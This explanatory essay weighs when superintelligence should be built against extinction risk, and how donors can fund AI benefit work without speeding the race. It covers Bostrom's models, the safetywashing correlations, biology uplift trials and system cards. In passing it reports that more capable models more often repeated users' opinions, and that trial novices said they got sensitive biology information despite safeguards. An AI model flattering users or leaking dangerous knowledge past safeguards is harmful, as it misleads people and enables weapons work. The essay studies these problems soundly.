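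Haggstrom calls Bostrom's attitude "shockingly elitist" because the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. He also doubts that many people would accept a high risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

A reader of the forum version similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the trade-offs first. He added that working them out doesn't require settling who ought to decide, and that the real decision probably won't come from an ideal process anyway. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address Haggstrom's point about what a company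 may do to people who haven't agreed.

Consent matters here because people's interests differ so much. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Suppose again that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Under the stripped-down rule, a frail person with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch once the risk is below 50%, while a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait until it is below about 1%.

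Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours faster AI development, because they tend to have fewer years left to live. This is true of poor people on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. But the argument depends on poor people receiving new AI-developed treatments soon after everyone else. If rich people got them decades earlier, the poor would face the same risk of extinction as the rich for a much smaller benefit.

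### Children and later generations

Haggstrom points out that many living people care about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. He adds that leaving them for later work doesn't excuse the omission, because writers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if politicians might act on it. He made a similar complaint in 2016 about an earlier calculation, in which Bostrom valued a tiny reduction in existential risk at more than a hundred million lives. He worried that politicians might take it literally.

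Bostrom's models allow for people who care about their relatives. An old man may want a later launch for his grandchildren's sake and a young woman an earlier one for her parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Some readers answered that people also want humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that his paper doesn't cover this wish, and said he was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality, not endorsing the person-affecting view.

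Even modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's model with 2.5% mortality is only 8 months. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. That sacrifice would allow a delay of about ten years, which would cut the risk to around 7%.

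It is unclear how much people would sacrifice. In research by Schubert and colleagues, people who were asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Governments also spend far more on people alive now than on protecting distant generations. These facts suggest that most people are not longtermists, but they don't show that most would be indifferent to being the last generation.

Another objection is that the person-affecting calculation gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. If so, life expectancy alone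 doesn't settle whether a launch is right.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Nobody has shown that people can live for 1,400 years, and several readers thought the number arbitrary. Replacing it with 60, for the case where superintelligence adds only 20 years, has a surprising effect on timing. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula then says to wait until the risk is about 6%:

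from a 20% risk: about 11 years

from a 50% risk: about 20 years

So a risk of up to 33% may be better than never having superintelligence but still much too high to accept today. The case for launching early depends on treatments working extremely well and on people being willing to gamble on them.

Failure could also be worse than death. Some readers feared that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else permanently. The simplest model treats every failure as a quick end. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a good year is good, the 97% threshold would fall to 49%:

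(1 − risk) × 1,400 − risk × 1,400 > 40, so risk < 49%

Other critics said the paper pays too little attention to curing diseases by other means. Bostrom considers what would happen if ordinary medicine or a more limited AI found a way to slow ageing. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at current rates. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. When a reader asked about this, he said that progress against ageing had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late.

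This objection is strong for short delays. Specialised AI programs already help find drugs such as rentosertib, and trials take up most of the time before a new drug reaches patients. A law that slowed the most powerful general systems but exempted specialised medical AI would delay fewer cures than Bostrom assumes in his models. The exemption would not prevent delays to treatments that only a superintelligence could discover.

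### What an extra year or two would cost

People who want AI to slow down disagree widely about how long the delay should be. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Haggstrom would delay its launch until a majority consents, which could take decades. He also criticised Amodei for ending *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, with the words "We have no time to lose". But in 2026 Amodei asked for "an extra year or two", even though he predicts a century of medical progress within a decade and so must think the delay would lead to many deaths.

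The table estimates the loss from a two-year delay under each model, and how far the risk of extinction would have to fall to make up for it. It assumes that the risk starts at 10%.

| Model | Cost of a two-year delay | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal view, no other threats | 2 years out of a billion | 1 in 500 million |
| Impersonal view, 0.1% yearly risk from other threats | 0.2% chance of extinction from something else | 0.2 points |
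| Bostrom's model, 2.5% mortality | about 400 million deaths | 4.5 points |
| The same model, actual deaths | 124 million deaths | 1.4 points |
| The same, if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 12 million deaths | 0.14 points |
| Jones's model, extra income loses value slowly | income worth up to 16 months of life per person | about 3 points |
| Jones's model, extra income loses value quickly | income worth up to 6 weeks of life per person | about 0.3 points |

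(The Jones rows use the simplified version above. They compare the income lost in two years with the 40 years of life that extinction would take from the average person.)

If two years of safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year, the risk would fall from 10% to 8.1%, or by 1.9 percentage points. That is enough to justify the delay in every row except Bostrom's with the inflated death rate and Jones's with income that loses value slowly. On the person-affecting view, the delay would save about 156 million expected lives (8.2 billion × 0.019) and lose at most 124 million.

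If the risk were only 1%, the same research would lower it by 0.19 percentage points and save about 16 million expected lives. A delay would then lead to far more deaths than it prevented if superintelligence would have stopped nearly all deaths immediately. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of them, the delay would still save slightly more lives than it lost. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases quickly therefore has a serious humanitarian reason to oppose Amodei's request if they put the extinction risk at 1%, whereas anyone who puts it at 10% has a reason to support the request even if they give no weight to future generations.

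All of this assumes that the extra time goes into making AI safer. A pause can easily achieve less, and Bostrom lists many ways it could do harm. Development might move into secret military programmes. Better chips and methods could accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might make people less willing to stop again later, when stopping would do more good.

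Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so one company alone can't provide Amodei's extra year or two. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

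## Choosing benefit work that does not add to the risk

A worldwide pause on training more powerful models wouldn't end an after-school tutoring programme or switch off a program that reads X-rays. Much AI benefit work uses models that already exist, so a donor can pay for it and still want the race to superintelligence to slow down. But some projects that help people also add to the danger. Four questions can help a donor find them:

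1. Does the project need more capable models than those that exist?
2. Does it bring money or prestige to the companies racing to build such models?
3. Does it spread a dangerous skill?
4. Does it strengthen defences against disaster, or the public's ability to oversee AI?

A yes to any of these questions counts against a project, except for the last, where it counts in the project's favour. The size of each effect matters more than the number of yeses, because almost any use of AI earns some company a little money.

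| Project | Needs better models? | Helps the race? | Spreads a dangerous skill? | Strengthens defences or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-language datasets | No | A little | Slightly, since scammers could use them too | Yes, because more people can test AI in their own language |
| Clinic assistant | No | Very little | No | Slightly, if it helps clinics notice outbreaks |
| General biology model | For the boldest hopes | Yes, if it sells well or makes headlines | Possibly a very dangerous one | Yes, if it leads to vaccines and tests |
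| AI for alternative proteins | Not for recipes, but perhaps for very cheap meat | Very little | Not usually | Slightly, if fewer crowded farms mean fewer new diseases |

The clinic assistant, AI Consult, shows how small the effect on the race can be. Penda's use of it would bring the model's developer only about $16,000 a year, enough to pay for about six days of an AI company researcher's work if the researcher costs $1 million a year.

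The prestige an AI company gains from benefit work is harder to measure. A company that can point to nurses in Rwanda using its model may find it easier to hire staff or to talk politicians out of a strict law. Donors can limit this effect by paying for software that works with several companies' models and by publishing trial results even when they are disappointing.

AI work on alternative proteins raises few of these worries, because the models that search for recipes are small and learn from measurements of plant ingredients. Programs that design proteins for growing meat from cells are more like the biology model in the table. A donor who is uneasy about those programs can fund only the ingredient data.

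### What AI could still do if progress stopped

In September 2026 Mark Suzman of the Gates Foundation said the foundation would want to build language datasets "even if AI was frozen right now". He added that he neither expected nor was calling for a freeze, according to The Tribune's *Bill Gates pushes for ‘smart use’ of AI*. He was describing a new coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, that hopes to reach more than 3 billion people over five years by making AI work in more languages.

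The foundation gives an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman might tell a chatbot that her water has broken and have it translated as "thrown away water". A health worker who relied on the translation could miss that she was in labour. Better language data could correct such mistakes in existing models. Google is already paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district in India. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic admitted to the Associated Press that the company's products lag in many African languages.

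A freeze would make these datasets more valuable. If models keep improving, a model in 2029 may learn good Yoruba from far fewer recordings, so a dataset paid for today may only give Yoruba speakers a good voice service a few years sooner. Under a freeze, they might never get one without the recordings.

Most of the benefits measured in trials would also continue under a freeze. The tutoring in Nigeria, Penda's clinic assistant and the tuberculosis software need nothing newer than the AI they already use. Better models would not supply the electricity, laboratory tests and trained staff that many schools and clinics lack. Suzman makes a related argument in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026). He writes that a handful of wealthy countries have most of the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI, and that progress reaches everyone else only if people deliberately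 make that happen.

Other benefits do need more capable AI. They include the century of medical progress that Amodei forecasts within a decade, treatments that make old bodies young, and the fastest economic growth that forecasters predict. Cultivated meat that costs less than chicken may need it too. Even the language projects would lose something in a freeze, because a clinic's chatbot gives better answers whenever its underlying model improves, at no cost to the donor. A freeze would therefore sacrifice some benefits, but most of them are still forecasts.

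### Building the defence before the danger

A donor can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced this idea as "differential technological development". He argued that people probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how quickly different technologies develop. He thought they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests, and slower work on anything that would help make weapons.

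Suppose a dangerous tool will become widely available in 2030 and a defence against it in 2034:

years without a defence = 2034 − 2030 = 4

Suppose a danger arrives in 2030 and the defence against it in 2034, leaving people exposed for four years. A project that brings both forward by two years still leaves them exposed for four. If it brings only the defence forward by two years, they are exposed for two. They are also exposed for two years if it brings the defence forward by three years, to 2031, and the danger by one, to 2029. A project that speeds up the danger a little can therefore still be worth funding if it speeds up the defence more.

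In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest giving priority to technologies that defend against a danger, make a risky technology safer, or replace it. They compare this to climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies to replace dirtier ones. Alternative proteins could count as a replacement, since they might reduce the number of crowded farms where diseases spread.

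The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues cautiously conclude that both are sometimes possible, and the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), keeps that conclusion. The predictions are hard, and people who accept the principle can still disagree completely about the most important case, superintelligence. Bostrom's original paper listed it among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it at the top of the list of technologies to stop.

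Another objection is that safety and general ability are hard to separate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They scored 26 chat models on general ability, using standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and maths, and checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' scores on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

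| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Treating different groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

A company that trains a larger model can expect a better score on the ethics test and could advertise it as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". A donor has little reason to pay for improvements that would come anyway. But more capable models were worse at disagreeing with their users, so research on that problem could bring improvements that ordinary progress would not. The models are more than two years old and the correlations may have changed, but a donor can ask for the same check on any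 new safety test.

The check does not show whether a more capable model is safer overall, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful both to a nurse and to someone who wants to hurt people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design weapons, which GPT-2 was too weak to do.

### Why biology is the hardest case

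The knowledge that helps a scientist develop a vaccine can also help someone develop a weapon. AI companies and governments worry most about beginners, because they far outnumber trained scientists.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI gives beginners such skills. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that medical researchers do but that a weapon-maker might also need to master. Everyone could search the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

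Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the main series of tasks. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further before they gave up or ran out of time. The researchers pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

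This result is reassuring, but less so than it seems. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

AI helped beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

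The most likely reason for the difference is that laboratory work takes practice as well as knowledge. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. Medical AI likewise gets excellent exam results but has small effects on patients. This gap may narrow as models get better at guiding people through practical work, or as machines take over more of it.

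AI companies publish their own judgements in system cards, which are safety reports on new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model gives only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons. It was less certain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that a well-resourced team couldn't use the model in place of the rare specialists needed for a new kind of weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion and noted that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. It knew of no new automated test for this danger since May.

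Some of the conclusions depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model is no more capable than the company's strongest model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares that model with Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic has underestimated the danger of its strongest model, these comparisons will not reveal it. The company also has a financial interest in finding that its models are safe to sell.

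The greater uncertainty in 2026 is therefore about trained people. This makes the donor's problem harder, because trained people are also the ones who develop vaccines. Suppose a biology model helps them save 10,000 lives a year but also makes an attack that would kill 10 million people more likely. The harm cancels the benefit if the yearly chance of an attack rises by:

10,000 ÷ 10 million = 0.1 percentage points

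Nobody can measure a change that small, so the donor can't show that the model does more good than harm, but she can look for a safer way to get the same medical benefit. A program that reads X-rays can't help anyone make a weapon. Paying for trials, or for factories that can make vaccines quickly, brings treatments to patients sooner without spreading dangerous knowledge. If a project needs a powerful general biology model, she could insist that the developer give access only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. She could also insist that outside experts test the model before each release.

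### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present needs

Some critics think that work on extinction risk draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this complaint for poorer countries, warning that rich people may work to prevent future suffering while ignoring present suffering.

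AlgorithmWatch's position is more moderate than either. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable and to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs any violation of people's rights today. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety as a sign of where the money goes. They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits.

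The last argument is doubtful, since the laws and treaties proposed to prevent extinction would stop companies from training their most valuable products. Concern about extinction also doesn't have to depend on counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp are more convincing when they say that some routes to disaster get too little attention because they are hard to model. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise argues that harm from today's AI could make other catastrophes more likely.

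In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe changes what people worry about. In three experiments in 2024, they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none.

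The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only exception was in the second experiment, where people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no such drop.

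These results are strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years, and the participants had no budgets to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A parliament with time for only one AI law may well have to choose which danger to address.

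Donors give little to AI risk work compared with what poor people need. Moving all of that money into foreign aid would raise aid by only about 1%. The choice can matter much more within a single foundation, because the same money could have gone to health charities. But a foundation that has compared the two and chosen AI risk is not distracted, although it may have chosen badly.

Talk of extinction may not even be good at getting attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested their messages on 1,063 people, but saying you are concerned is much easier than joining a campaign, so the test can't show which message would get people to act. Still, campaigners for safer AI may have practical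 reasons to talk about present harms.

Similar doubts apply to the claim that warnings about extinction benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the timing, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry. Even if the warnings did attract investment, that would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

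### Whether promised cures excuse haste

The opposite complaint is that AI companies use future benefits to dismiss objections to what they are doing now. Müller and Spielkamp cite Demis Hassabis, who answered a question about AI's energy use in August 2025 by saying that the benefits would "far outweigh the energy costs". Nobody can check this yet, and the people who pay for the energy may not be the ones who benefit.

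A promised cure is a reason to build more powerful AI quickly only if the cure depends on that AI. Rentosertib is already in its final trial, so it would not be delayed if every company stopped training new models for a year. A drug that only next year's model could discover would arrive a year late, and some patients would die in that year. In some analyses of the best time to launch superintelligence, the harm from such a delay outweighs the gain in safety. But shortening that drug's trials by a year would make up for the delay.

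A company's other actions can show how seriously to take its promises. If it promises to cure disease but spends nothing on trials or on getting treatments to poor countries, people have reason to suspect that the promise is an excuse. That would be unfair to say of everyone who makes such promises. Amodei makes some of the boldest, but he has also asked for a slower pace, and his company is working with the Gates Foundation on vaccines.

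Suzman's remarks are also easy to misuse as an argument for building stronger models quickly. He said that the language work must go "full speed ahead" while some AI companies were calling for slower development of advanced models. But he was talking about making existing tools useful to people who can't use them yet, and he also wanted governments to regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and on children. A donor who hears that AI must move faster for the sake of the sick can ask whether a treatment needs a better model or funding for a trial.
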